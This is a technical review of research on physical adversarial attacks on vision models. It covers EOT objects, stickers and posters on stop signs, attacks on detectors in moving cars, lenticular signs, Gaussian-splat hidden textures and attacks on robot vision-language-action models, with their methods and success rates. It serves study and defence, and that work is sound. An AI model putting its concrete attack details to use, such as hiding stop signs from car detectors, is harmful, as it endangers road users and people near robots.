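In simulation, Inception-v3 gave the unaltered objects the target label in only 0.01% of poses, so the targeted successes are almost entirely due to the pattern. The untargeted successes can't all be credited to the pattern, because the classifier mislabelled the objects in 31% of poses without it and 99% with it.

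The success rate also varied much more between the 3D objects (standard deviation 21.7 percentage points) than between the flat images (4.4 points). EOT usually worked very well on the 3D objects, but for some pairs of object and target it failed in many poses.

For the prints, the researchers added random lighting, camera noise and colour errors to the simulation, because their printer reproduced colours badly. When the targeted attack failed, it usually still succeeded as an untargeted one. The remaining 16 photographs of the turtle and 31 of the baseball got another wrong label, often one related to the target. After "rifle", the most common label for the turtle was "revolver", followed by "holster". The baseball was often labelled "coffee" or "bakery".

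Two prints are too few to show how much an attack's success rate typically drops from simulation to physical objects. The researchers took the photographs while walking around the objects and moving the camera up and down, so the viewpoints weren't a random sample either. Even the turtle narrowly misses the strict standard of fooling the classifier in every view, since two photographs still received a turtle label.

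### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked real, full-size signs in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, also minimises an average loss over many conditions, but it uses real photographs of the sign from various distances and angles as well as simulated changes. They argue that simulation alone can miss physical effects. The loss also penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

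A mask keeps the change inside chosen areas of the sign. To choose these areas, the researchers first optimised a perturbation over the whole sign, with a penalty that favours changing as few pixels as possible. The changes gathered where the classifier was most sensitive. The researchers then confined the stickers to those areas and optimised again. They shaped the mask to look like graffiti or abstract art, which people are used to seeing on signs.

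They tried to make two classifiers mislabel other signs as speed limits. LISA-CNN recognises 17 kinds of US road sign with 91% accuracy, and GTSRB-CNN recognises German signs, plus the US stop sign, with 95.7% accuracy.

| Alteration to a stop sign | Classifier | Stationary tests | Drive-by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster resembling a faded sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not tested |
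| Abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

An altered sign counted as a success only if the classifier labelled an unaltered sign correctly from the same position.

In the drive-by tests, a car approached the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 miles per hour, and the researchers classified every tenth frame. The attack succeeded on 85% of these frames, producing the same wrong label each time, so that label would almost certainly win the rolling majority vote that Lu and colleagues had proposed.

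The stationary tests used 15 camera positions, from 5 to 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The graffiti stickers failed to fool the classifier from five positions, all at 10 feet or closer, and fooled it from every position further away. Distance had destroyed the fine patterns on the Illinois prints, but the stickers still worked, probably because they were large and plain enough for a camera to resolve.

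The tests provide less evidence about angle, because 11 of the 15 positions were within 15 degrees of head-on and the researchers tried 45 and 60 degrees only from 5 feet away. The poster and the abstract-art stickers fooled LISA-CNN even at those two angles, but a single photograph per position is weak evidence.

Eykholt and colleagues also put a sticker on a coffee mug to try to make Inception-v3 label it "cash machine". This worked in ten of 14 photographs. The model labelled the other four, all taken from 24 inches (61 centimetres) or more, "pitcher", so it mislabelled the mug in all 14. But the camera was always either straight in front of the mug or 15 degrees to one side. Only one of 12 photographs spaced 30 degrees apart around a mug would fall within that range.

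### The dispute over cropping

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the Eykholt team's pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues blamed the way the other team had prepared its pictures. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each frame to the sign by hand, and their software then resized the crop to 32 by 32 pixels. A sign 40 feet away therefore filled the classifier's input just as a sign 5 feet away did, but with less detail. If the resizing also stretched a narrow, slanted sign back to a square, it would remove much of the effect of angle. On this account, the experiment had hardly tested whether the stickers survive a change of viewpoint.

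Eykholt and colleagues tested part of this objection by cropping the pictures at random, with most of the sign still in view. With the abstract-art stickers, LISA-CNN gave the target label 70% of the time and any wrong label 90% of the time. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%. Careful cropping had helped the attack produce the target label, but the classifiers made mistakes without it. Random crops are still roughly centred on the sign, so the objection partly holds for distance.

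Lu and colleagues also raised a more theoretical puzzle. If one pattern works over a whole range of distances and angles, the network's errors must line up across all those views, and nothing in training seems to make them do so. EOT suggests that training doesn't need to line them up if enough patterns fool the network from each view, because an optimiser can search among those patterns for one that works from nearly all the views. The attacks on the turtle and the baseball involved no cropping to a standard shape, and they succeeded over far larger rotations than the road-sign tests covered.

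### Detectors in a moving car

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) soon extended these attacks to detectors in *ShapeShifter*. They applied EOT to Faster R-CNN by averaging the loss over the detector's candidate boxes as well as over random transformations. They changed only the red part of a stop sign, leaving the lettering white.

Indoors, the sign meant to look like a person fooled the detector in 14 of 15 positions and was labelled "person" in 13. The researchers then drove towards it with a real stop sign standing next to it. Faster R-CNN detected the real sign in all 405 frames but recognised the altered one as a stop sign in only one. It labelled the altered sign "person" in 190 frames and found nothing there in the other 214. Two other altered signs were not recognised as stop signs for 445 and 367 frames. A majority vote over frames would not have corrected these errors.

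The attack failed at 60 degrees, where the detector recognised all three signs. Chen and colleagues explain that they hadn't simulated the distortion that such a steep angle causes. The patterns also transferred badly. Seven other detectors each found the untargeted sign in at least 12 of the 15 indoor photographs.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) also extended their own method, adding random changes of position, size and perspective to the optimisation because a sign can appear anywhere in the picture and at any size. Their poster and stickers each hid a stop sign from a version of YOLO in about 85% of indoor video frames. Outdoors, the poster worked in 72.5% of frames and the stickers in 63.5%. The poster also transferred to Faster R-CNN, fooling it in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. A majority vote over the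 whole outdoor video would therefore have defeated the transferred attack, but neither of the direct attacks on YOLO.

By December 2017, three of the four Illinois researchers had made signs of their own that fooled Faster R-CNN from many views. In video frames with the pattern pasted in digitally, the detector found three altered signs in only 12 of 260 frames. When Lu and colleagues printed the signs and drove past them, the results were much weaker:

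| | Altered sign detected | Real sign nearby detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sign 1 | 65% | 58% |
| Sign 2 | 43% | 48% |
| Sign 3 | 37% | 74% |

Only the third sign, which had by far the most extreme pattern, was clearly more effective than no attack. The real signs were smaller than the altered ones, so they were probably harder to detect, and this may hide some of the effect of the other two patterns. Patterns limited to one region of the sign worked only occasionally, even in digital images.

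### What the 2017 exchange left open

Lu and colleagues had asked in July whether an attacker could make one pattern that works from most viewpoints in a wide range. The turtle, the road-sign stickers and the drive-by videos showed that this is possible, so changing the view is not a reliable defence.

We learn little from these successes about how large or noticeable the pattern has to be. When Chen and colleagues made the "person" pattern fainter, its success rate indoors fell from 87% to 13%. Gilmer and colleagues called the altered road signs "far from subtle" and pointed out that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway.

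Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns are also not guaranteed to work outside the range of conditions that the attacker sampled. Their simulation let the object turn in any direction but varied the camera's distance only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. A car that approaches an object from 250 feet away to 25 feet away changes its distance by a factor of ten. In their December paper, Lu and colleagues likewise described the turtle as fooling classifiers from a roughly fixed distance. Eykholt and colleagues covered a much wider range of distances, but with flat signs and cropped pictures. Neither Athalye's group nor Eykholt's turned a solid object all the way round while also changing the distance a lot.

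An attacker could sample a wider range of viewpoints, but the perturbation would have to be larger. The attacker would still need to know roughly where the camera will be, which is easier for a road sign than for a mug that people can pick up.

### Physical tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments, some on newer classifiers, confirm that optimising over several views helps on real objects. In the main experiment of *VIPA*, Han and colleagues projected patterns onto five scenes and photographed each from 20 camera positions that they hadn't used in the optimisation. They compared their attack with SPAA and CAPAA, two earlier projector attacks that simulate a single fixed view. The classifiers were a vision transformer, Inception-v3 and the 2023 convolutional network ConvNeXt V2.

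| Attack | Views simulated | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAA | 1 | 58.3% | 7.2% |
| CAPAA | 1 | 56.9% | 18.8% |
| VIPA | 18 | 74.9% | 32.0% |

The single-view attacks did surprisingly well when any wrong label would do, but some of this success may not be due to the patterns. Han and colleagues take the majority label as the true one, so a view that already had a different label before the attack can count as a success. The targeted column is more informative because few unaltered views would happen to get the target label. In that column, optimising over 18 views raised success by 13 percentage points over the better of the two earlier methods.

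Success also varied a lot with the object. The later test of different numbers of training views used three other scenes, and the untargeted attack reached 90.9% success with 18 views. None of the methods could make the classifiers label a teddy bear "sunscreen", probably because the two look so different. The object also has to stay still, since even a slight movement shifts the projected pattern on its surface.

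*VIPA* tests a wide range of angles but a narrow range of distances. For one scene, an envelope, the test cameras ranged from 57 degrees left to 47 degrees right, but all were between 0.63 and 0.75 metres away. The farthest camera was about 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, as in the simulations used to make the turtle. A projector also lights only one side of an object, so the test couldn't include views from behind.

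*The Outline of Deception* (2025) varies the distance more. It describes patterns printed around the edges of traffic signs, which fooled sign classifiers from several distances and angles but succeeded less often as the camera moved away. The signs were printed on A4 paper, as in the first Illinois experiment, so each test distance corresponds to a longer one for a full-size sign on the road.

The effect of angle isn't always smooth. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) reports tests of printed patches at various distances and at horizontal and vertical angles. Its patches, built from blocks of similar colour that survive rescaling better, beat an older design at most angles. The researchers expected patches to work best head-on and steadily worse towards the sides, but they describe the performance of physical attacks as erratic and suspect that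 lighting and losses in the camera also matter. A test at only two or three angles could therefore give a misleading picture of the angles in between.

Much of the other recent evidence comes from detectors. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), researchers filmed a person in patterned clothes turning in a full circle at several distances. Earlier physical tests of this kind had used a distance of 4 metres. The full circle matters because a flat patch on someone's chest goes out of view when they turn round, while clothes can carry the pattern on every side. The clothes fooled several detectors that had defences against such patterns.

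*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tests a printed patch 24 centimetres wide at combinations of distance and angle, and reports that it tolerates ordinary changes in viewpoint well. Each combination had 20 trials. A patch that worked in ten of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 70%, so small differences between neighbouring angles may be due to chance.

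Attacks also still succeed less often in front of a real camera than in simulation. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a 1:18 model car wrapped in a printed pattern and photographed from various angles and distances. The attack succeeded in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the family of detectors, a lower rate than in the simulator. The paper attributes the drop mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *AdvScene* says that evaluation of physical attacks is still limited and calls for more systematic tests in realistic scenes. For classifiers, a useful test would be to photograph an altered object and an untouched copy from the same positions all the way round, with the farthest distance at least ten times the nearest.

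## How much more does it cost to fool every view?

The turtle and the altered road signs don't show how much harder it is to fool a classifier from every view than from one. To cover more views, an attacker can accept a more visible pattern, a lower success rate or more computation. An ideal experiment would hold two of these fixed, widen the range of viewpoints and measure the third. Few published experiments come close to this, so most available figures mix the effect of the extra views with other effects.

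### A hundredfold gap

Athalye and colleagues write that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. A perturbation that only has to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees can be smaller than one that also has to survive shifts and changes of scale. Some ranges are too wide for any perturbation to survive. A transformation that replaced every pixel with a random value, for instance, would erase whatever the attacker had added.

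Their measurements seem to confirm this. For the 1,000 flat photographs, EOT changed the picture by an average of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ LAB colour units per pixel. For the 200 combinations of 3D object and target label, the average was 5.9 × 10⁻³, or about 105 times as much.

This does not show what it takes to fool a classifier from every side, because the two experiments differed in more than the range of rotation. The flat pictures also had to fool the classifier despite noise and changes of brightness, which the simulated 3D objects did not. The 3D objects, however, appeared against random background colours.

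The researchers also tuned the two attacks differently. They used one fixed value of $\lambda$, the penalty on visible changes, for all the flat pictures. For each 3D object and target, they kept the pattern with the smallest of four $\lambda$ values that produced the target label in over 90% of 100 new poses. A smaller $\lambda$ penalises visible changes less, so this rule, taken literally, tends to select larger perturbations, which may explain some of the gap. However, the 3D attack succeeded less often, and matching the flat attack's success rate would probably have required even larger changes.

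In the linear model, a factor of 105 would require about 11,000 views with completely unrelated gradients. Conflicting gradients could produce it with far fewer views, but nothing in the model suggests that rotation alone would lead to a factor this large. A better test would use one object and one target label, fix the success rate, and measure how the perturbation grows as the range of views widens from the front view to a full circle.

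### A shoe seen from 64,800 directions

Yao, So and colleagues (2020), in *On Multiview Robustness of 3D Adversarial Attacks*, asked whether an attack could succeed from every viewpoint. They photographed real objects, reconstructed them as 3D models, and changed only the surface colours. Their simulated camera stayed at a fixed distance and took a picture at every whole degree around the object and every whole degree of elevation, for a total of 360 × 180 = 64,800 pictures.

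The attack goes through a set of training views and skips those the classifier already gets wrong. For the rest, it changes each texture value by 0.001 in whichever direction raises the loss. It stops only when the classifier mislabels every training view. This stopping rule is closer than EOT's average to requiring that every view fool the classifier.

Before the attack, Inception-v3 mislabelled 34.94% of the 64,800 pictures of a grey running shoe. After an attack trained on views three degrees apart (7,200 views), it mislabelled all of them. Training on views ten degrees apart (648 views) still gave a success rate above 99%.

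Yao and colleagues give exact figures for four other objects in a shorter version of the paper, *Multiview-Robust 3D Adversarial Examples of Real-world Objects*:

| Object | Mislabelled before | After training on 7,200 views | After training on 648 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black running shoe | 34.8% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Pineapple | 8.8% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Power drill | 23.0% | 99.99% | 99.8% |
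| Teddy bear | 10.2% | 99.9% | 81.9% |

The pineapple and the teddy bear are the most informative, since Inception-v3 recognised both from about 90% of views before the attack. The attack fooled the classifier on all 648 training views of the bear, but it still labelled about 18% of the full set correctly, so 648 views aren't always enough.

The attack doesn't have to generalise far in this test. With training views every three degrees, no test view is more than one degree from a training view in either direction. Even with views every ten degrees, the largest gap is five. The grid also over-represents views from above and below. A third of the pictures come from within 30 degrees of directly above or below the object, although these directions cover only 13% of the sphere around it. These views may explain some of the errors on the unaltered shoes.

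The test was also easier than a real attack in several ways. Any wrong label counted as a success, the experiment took place entirely in simulation, and the camera's distance never changed. For one object, Yao and colleagues found that the pattern worked over a range of distances, but outside that range some views were labeled correctly again.

Near-total success is nonetheless plausible when any wrong label will do. Even EOT's targeted patterns left almost no simulated poses with the correct label.

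### The price of the shoe

Yao and colleagues say that people can't notice the change to the shoe, but they don't report its total size. The step size would normally give an upper limit on the change, but the paper describes the method in two ways. According to the equations, the attack adds up the loss over all the training views and takes one step per pass. The attack on Inception-v3 needed up to 19 passes, so by this description no texture value could have changed by more than 0.019. If texture values run from 0 to 1, this is about five brightness steps out of 255, which would be a remarkably small change for fooling a classifier from every side.

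According to the pseudocode, however, the attack takes a step for each view that the classifier still gets right. That could mean thousands of steps in the first pass alone, so the step size may not usefully limit how large the pattern gets. The result therefore shows that one pattern can fool the classifier in every view of these objects, but not how small that pattern can be.

The computation is easier to estimate. An attacker who makes 19 passes over 7,200 views must render and classify about 137,000 pictures, compared with 19 pictures for 19 steps against a single view. If 648 views needed the same number of passes, the total would be about 12,000 pictures. The increase is large in relative terms, but an attacker with a graphics processor can easily handle it.

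Yao and colleagues also made a pattern for the grey shoe against each of 12 convolutional networks and tested it on the other 11. The pattern made against Inception-v3 transferred best and fooled every other network from at least 93% of views. The one made against MNASNet, a small network designed for phones, fooled AlexNet from only 46% of views. AlexNet already mislabelled the unaltered shoe from 36% of views, so the pattern added only about 10 percentage points.

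Some patterns may have transferred better because they were larger. More passes of the attack allow bigger changes to the texture, and the attack needed 19 passes against Inception-v3 but only six against MNASNet. Patterns that took more passes generally transferred better. The main exception was the pattern made against GoogLeNet, which took eight passes and fooled every other network from at least 86% of views. A fair comparison would give all 12 patterns the same perturbation budget.

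### What happens when the range widens

*MeshAdv* (2018) reports one of the few experiments that varies the range of views. The attack keeps the object's colours but slightly moves the points that define its surface, which changes how light falls on it. With one fixed camera position, the network gave the attacker's target label in 99.8% to 100% of cases on average, depending on the network. People who saw the altered objects for two seconds and then chose between the true label and the target label were right 99.3% of the time.

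The researchers then optimised a single shape over five, ten or 15 camera angles and tested it from 20 new angles within the same range. The table gives the share of new views that received the target label:

| Training views | 15-degree range | 35-degree range | 60-degree range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

In each row, success falls as the range widens, partly because the same number of views is spread more thinly. Five views are about three degrees apart in the narrowest range and 12 degrees apart in the widest. Comparing five views over 15 degrees, ten over 35 and 15 over 60 keeps the spacing at three to four degrees. Success still falls, from 67% to 58% to 48%, so a wider range seems to be harder even with similar spacing. This evidence is weak, however, because small differences in spacing may matter a lot. With 15 views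 over 35 degrees, or one every 2.3 degrees, success was 74%, higher than with five views over 15 degrees.

The widest range of views in this experiment covers only a sixth of a circle, yet the attack did much worse than the one on the running shoe, which covered every direction. The shoe attack accepted any wrong label and trained on hundreds or thousands of views. It also changed colours, which may give an attacker more freedom than small changes of shape. The two results are therefore compatible, but a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the target, the number of training views and the kind of change allowed.

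*MeshAdv* also gives a reason to be cautious about attacks that use the same simulator for training and testing. When the altered shapes were rendered with more realistic software, under the same camera and lights, only about 60% still fooled the classifiers, and the classifiers rarely chose the target label. Each shape had been optimised for a single view, so a pattern optimised over many views might work better in a new renderer, but the running shoe was not tested in one.

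### Separate noise or shared noise

Two studies by overlapping groups come closer to the ideal experiment by comparing single-view and shared perturbations at the same budget. Ergezer and colleagues rendered ten pictures of each of five objects. They made the noise from five pictures of each object, tested it on the other five, and measured the true-label confidence of MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network. A budget of 1 means each pixel value may change by up to 1% of the brightness range.

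At that budget, separate noise for each picture, made with the fast gradient sign method, lowered the average confidence on those pictures from 0.70 to 0.11. One noise pattern shared by all five views lowered it only to 0.27. Shared noise worked better on new views, where the confidence was 0.65 without noise. It lowered the confidence to 0.51, while separate noise lowered it only to 0.62. This advantage disappeared at larger budgets. At 10%, separate noise lowered the confidence on new views to 0.19 and shared noise lowered it to 0.31.

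The study also included an iterative attack, but that comparison isn't very useful. At a budget of 1%, the attack left the confidence at 0.62 even on the pictures it was attacking. An iterative attack should normally beat a single-step one, so this one was probably poorly tuned.

Green, Ergezer and Zeybey (2024), in *Targeted View-Invariant Adversarial Perturbations for 3D Object Recognition*, repeated the comparison with 121 objects and 1,210 pictures. They gave the iterative attack and their shared-noise attack, VIAP, 20 steps each. In the targeted version, the goal was to raise the classifier's confidence in a randomly chosen wrong label:

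| Budget | Separate noise, own picture | Shared noise, training views | Separate noise, new view | Shared noise, new view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

The first two columns of results show how much the attack weakens when it must use the same noise for all the training views. At the smallest budget, the average confidence in the target falls from 0.91 to 0.73. The difference almost vanishes at a budget of 1 and is gone at 3. In the untargeted version, sharing the noise hardly mattered even at the smallest budget, because both attacks drove the confidence in the true label almost to zero on the training pictures.

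Shared noise also works much better on new views, though not as well as on the training views. At a budget of 3, the average confidence in the target is 0.97 on the training views and 0.61 on new ones. Making one targeted pattern that works on new views is therefore harder than the first two columns suggest.

The targeted attack became weaker at budgets above 10. At a budget of 50, shared noise raised the confidence in the target to only 0.11 on new views. A larger budget still permits every smaller perturbation, so the optimisation must have missed better solutions, and the results at large budgets understate what an attacker could do.

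Both studies added the noise to finished pictures rather than to an object's surface, so it stayed fixed in the frame instead of moving with the object as paint does. It isn't obvious which kind of perturbation is harder to make. Noise added to a picture reaches the classifier undistorted and can change the background too. But the same noise has to work in every view, whereas paint on one side of an object doesn't affect views of the opposite side.

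Shared noise would mainly help an attacker who can't prepare a new perturbation for each picture, for example because the pictures come from live video.

### Attacks built with Gaussian splats

Several attacks from 2025 and 2026 use Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs called splats. Each splat has a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. Software fits the splats to photographs of the scene and can then render it from new viewpoints, usually much faster than a neural radiance field. The renderer is also differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how a change to the scene would affect the classifier's output from any angle.

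*VIPA*, the projector attack, uses splats to simulate how projected light will look on real objects. The attack starts with a plain grey projection and adjusts it step by step. It strengthens the pattern if the classifiers' confidence in the intended result is too low in at least one view, or if the average colour change is below a preset limit. Otherwise, it makes the pattern fainter.

This procedure may explain why the visible colour change of the untargeted attack hardly grew between one training view and 18. The attack keeps strengthening the pattern until it reaches the preset limit, however few views it has to fool. If the limit was the same in every run, the colour changes would have been similar regardless of the number of views. A better measure of how much harder it is to fool more views would be the faintest pattern that reaches a given success rate with each number of views.

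A simulator should also vary the lighting. *R-PGA* (2026) designs physical camouflage with splats that can be relit, so an attacker can vary the light as well as the camera position.

*Tex3D* (2026) compares single-frame and multi-frame attacks on vision-language-action models, not classifiers. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The attacks change the texture of an object in the scene. In one set of simulated tasks, the model OpenVLA failed 15.6% of the time without an attack and 24.6% of the time with random noise. A perturbation optimised on a single frame raised the failure rate to 75.1%, and the full method, which accounts for how the scene changes over time, raised it to 95.8%. In another set of tasks, the failure rate was 62.1% with the single-frame attack and 81.1% with the full method.

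Most of the damage therefore came from the single-frame attack. But a few bad movements can make a robot fail a task, so the attack may not have to fool the model in every frame. The difference between the two methods could be much larger when an attack has to fool a classifier from every view.

### Surfaces that change with the viewing angle

So far, each attacker has had to find one pattern for all the views. If the surface can look different from different angles, the attacker can use several patterns, each of which has to work only for the angles from which it is visible. In the linear model, one pattern for 12 views with unrelated gradients has to be 3.46 times as large as a single-view pattern. If two patterns serve six views each, each has to be only 2.45 times as large. If the gradients have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, using two patterns reduces the required size only from 1.67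 to 1.55 times that of a single-view pattern.

Lenticular printing is a cheap way to make such a surface. The printer cuts two images into thin strips, alternates the strips, and places them behind a sheet of narrow lenses. Each lens shows a strip of one image or the other depending on the viewing angle, as on postcards whose picture changes when tilted. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) used this method to make traffic signs that look different to a driver than to a camera mounted at another height on the same car.

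With the lenses they used, the driver's and the camera's viewing angles have to differ by 12.5 to 25 degrees. They tested three signs indoors from 1.9 metres away. The recognition system labelled one sign "speed limit 60" when the camera was 1.5 metres high and "no passing" when it was 0.8 or 0.5 metres high. The system's labels for the other two signs also changed as intended, and its confidence score was at the maximum each time.

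The attack uses no adversarial perturbation, so the attacker needs no access to the classifier. Adversarial training can't help, because the classifier correctly reads the sign visible from the camera's position. The mistake is assuming that everybody sees that same sign. An attacker who wants to fool the classifier from every side could start with two images, but each would still have to work over its own range of angles.

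In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020), Hoory, Shapira and colleagues put flat screens on a parked car and changed the patterns on them as a camera moved around it. They were responding to Lu and colleagues, who had asked in 2017 whether one example could work under most viewing conditions. They attacked the object detector YOLOv2 and counted a video frame as a success if YOLOv2 did not report a car.

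The number of screens mattered more than switching between patterns. When the camera moved around the back of the car, one screen with a fixed pattern succeeded in at most 43% of frames. Adding a second screen on the car's left side raised this to 74%. Switching between two sets of patterns raised the best result only to 81%, and it fell to 64% with three sets and 52% with four. When the camera filmed from the left, a single set of patterns succeeded in 90% of frames and two sets in 12%.

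In principle, extra patterns can't hurt, since the attacker could show the same one every time. But Hoory and colleagues divided their training pictures between the patterns, so each pattern was trained on fewer pictures, which may explain the worse results. Combining the best settings for the back and the side gave a success rate of 80% over a quarter-circle. They ran all these tests at a distance of four metres in an underground car park.

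An attack that uses a screen must also track the camera's position. Hoory and colleagues changed the patterns by hand and left tracking to future work. A screen, unlike a lenticular sign, shows everyone the same pattern at any one moment, so it can't adapt to two cameras viewing it from different angles at once. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes such screens as impractical for attacks on robot arms, where small objects lie scattered on a table. It instead optimises the texture of a 3D object so that one fixed pattern works across different viewpoints and object positions.

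A digital scene needs no lenses or screens. Each Gaussian splat normally stores its colour as a set of coefficients, typically 27, from which the renderer calculates a colour for each viewing direction. This lets the scene reproduce shiny surfaces and reflections. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes an attack, CLOAK, that uses these coefficients to hide textures that appear only from certain angles. A second attack, DAGGER, applies projected gradient descent directly to the splats.

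Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ComplicitSplat*, tested hidden textures against six object detectors. Their attacker downloads a published scene and renders about 25 views from the chosen range of angles. An image generator repaints the object in these views, for instance by covering a car with grass, and the attacker then adjusts the splats to match. Splat colours change smoothly with the angle, so the new texture would spill into neighbouring views if the attacker did not also train on unaltered pictures from the other angles. The process takes about 36 minutes on one powerful graphics processor and requires no access to the detectors.

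| Disguise | Success rate over six detectors |
|---|---|
| Car as grass, seen from above | 65.4% |
| Car as road, seen from above | 50.7% |
| Stop sign as clock | 58.6% |
| Stop sign as football | 40.3% |

These rates count only views from which the detector had found the untouched object, so they exclude errors it would have made anyway. They range from 11% to 100%, depending on the detector. The grass disguise worked at every height tested, from 12 to 30 metres above the car, a wider range of distances than in most of the physical experiments. But the attack exists only in the scene file, and Hull and colleagues did not try to reproduce it on a real car. It could still harm a company that uses a downloaded scene to train or test a robot.

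The attack was about as effective from the chosen angles when each splat had a single colour for all directions. One detector's accuracy score for the car fell from 0.79 to 0.48, compared with 0.49 when the colours could change with the viewing angle. Angle-dependent colour mainly helps the attacker hide the attack, since someone who inspects the scene from ground level sees an ordinary car.

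## Is a model that combines several views harder to fool?

Most of the attacks so far were against models that label one picture at a time. A multi-view model, which gives one answer for all the pictures, might resist an attack because the attacker can't alter some of the views, because the attacker made the pattern for a different kind of network, or because combining views makes errors harder to cause. Only the last is a benefit of combining views, and many published experiments don't separate the three.

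### One label from 12 views

Su, Maji and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-view Convolutional Neural Networks for 3D Shape Recognition*, introduced a widely copied design, the multi-view convolutional network (MVCNN). Twelve virtual cameras surround a computer model of an object, one every 30 degrees, and look slightly down on it. The first layers of an ordinary image network turn each picture into features, which are numbers that might respond to a curved edge or a handle. These layers use the same parameters for all 12 pictures. A pooling layer then keeps the largest of the 12 values for each feature:

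$$z_k=\max_{v=1,\dots,12} f_k(x_v)$$

Here $f_k(x_v)$ is the value of feature $k$ in picture $v$. The remaining layers turn the pooled features $z_k$ into a single label, just as they would for one picture.

Taking the maximum keeps a feature that shows up clearly in only a few views. If five of the 12 cameras can see a mug's handle, averaging the features across all 12 would dilute the evidence for it. Su and colleagues also tried averaging and found it worked less well.

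On ModelNet40, a collection of 3D computer models in 40 categories, an ordinary network given one picture per object was 85.1% accurate. Scoring 12 pictures separately and adding up the scores raised this to 88.6%, and MVCNN reached 89.9%. Most of the improvement came from having more views, and a smaller part came from the way MVCNN combines them.

Taking the maximum also means that an attacker who changes only one picture can add misleading evidence but can't remove evidence that other pictures contain. Raising a feature above its value in the other 11 pictures increases the pooled value by the full excess, whereas an average would divide the change by 12. Lowering a feature achieves much less, because the pooled value can only fall to the highest value among the other 11.

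### When the attacker can alter only some views

Sun and Sun attacked an MVCNN that was 94.5% accurate on ModelNet40. They used the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, and a version with momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step. They measured the network's drop in accuracy in percentage points.

When Sun and Sun altered only one of the 12 pictures, the network lost at most 1.03 points, even though the attack used the network's own gradients. It lost less than 0.3 points when they altered the least useful view. With the iterative method, the losses from 12 separate one-view attacks add up to only about 7 points, but the network lost 62 points when they altered all 12 pictures at once. In the one-view attacks, the unaltered pictures had prevented most of the errors. When they altered seven of the most important views together, the network lost only about 20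 points.

Taking the maximum across views can explain part of this. When seven pictures are altered, the maximum for each feature still can't fall below its highest value in the other five. The attacker could add enough misleading features to outweigh the correct ones, but evidently not with perturbations this small. In the linear model, an attacker who can alter only one of 12 averaged views needs a change 12 times as large as one who can alter them all. A larger perturbation might therefore have made the one-view attack work.

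This protection depends on what stops the attacker from changing the other views. A sticker on the front of a mug leaves the back unchanged, so a camera behind the mug still captures an unaltered view. But someone who uploads 12 photographs to a website can edit all 12, and someone who paints the whole mug changes every view.

Earlier frames can also serve as unaltered views. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked self-driving car detectors that combine current and recent sensor data. They note that past observations can retain evidence of an object even when the attack succeeds on the current one. They inserted a traffic cone at a fixed place in the world in recorded drives and generated its appearance in the earlier data too. For a camera-only detector, they also passed the attack's gradient back through the detector's memory, which hid the cone better than using the same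 altered history without this step.

Memory therefore protects a detector mainly against an attacker who doesn't take that memory into account. The detectors in this experiment receive pictures from six cameras, but the cone appeared only in the front camera's pictures, so the experiment doesn't test whether agreement between cameras makes a detector harder to fool.

### When the attacker can alter every view

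Sun and Sun conclude that multi-view models are more robust than single-view models. To test this, they trained one ordinary network on each of the 12 views and another on all 12 pictures joined into one large input. Direct attacks lowered these 13 networks' accuracy by 57.91 to 68.58 points. A direct attack on all of MVCNN's views lowered its accuracy by 61.57 to 62.60 points, well inside that range.

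The similarity is even clearer if one averages the losses of the 12 networks that each saw one view:

| Attack | Average loss, 12 single-view networks | Loss, MVCNN with all views altered |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 62.8 points | 62.6 points |
| Iterative | 62.7 points | 62.1 points |
| Momentum | 61.2 points | 61.6 points |

MVCNN lost less accuracy under the fast gradient sign attack than six of the 12 networks and more than the other six. It was right about 32% of the time after the attack, compared with an average of 29% for the single-view networks, but it had been about two points more accurate before it.

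Sun and Sun reach a different conclusion because they compare the single-view networks' losses with MVCNN's losses under a much weaker attack. The single-view networks faced attacks based on their own gradients, while MVCNN faced altered pictures made for those networks and lost at most 31.10 points.

The near-equal losses fit the linear model, in which separate perturbations don't have to be larger for 12 pictures than for one.

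However, the attacks in this experiment were probably weak. Under attack, both kinds of network were still right about 30% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among 40 categories. The iterative attack also did no more damage than the single-step one, although it could take up to 100 steps. Both results are unusual for networks with no defence. A stronger attack might reveal a difference between MVCNN and the single-view networks, in either direction.

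### One altered shape seen from six sides
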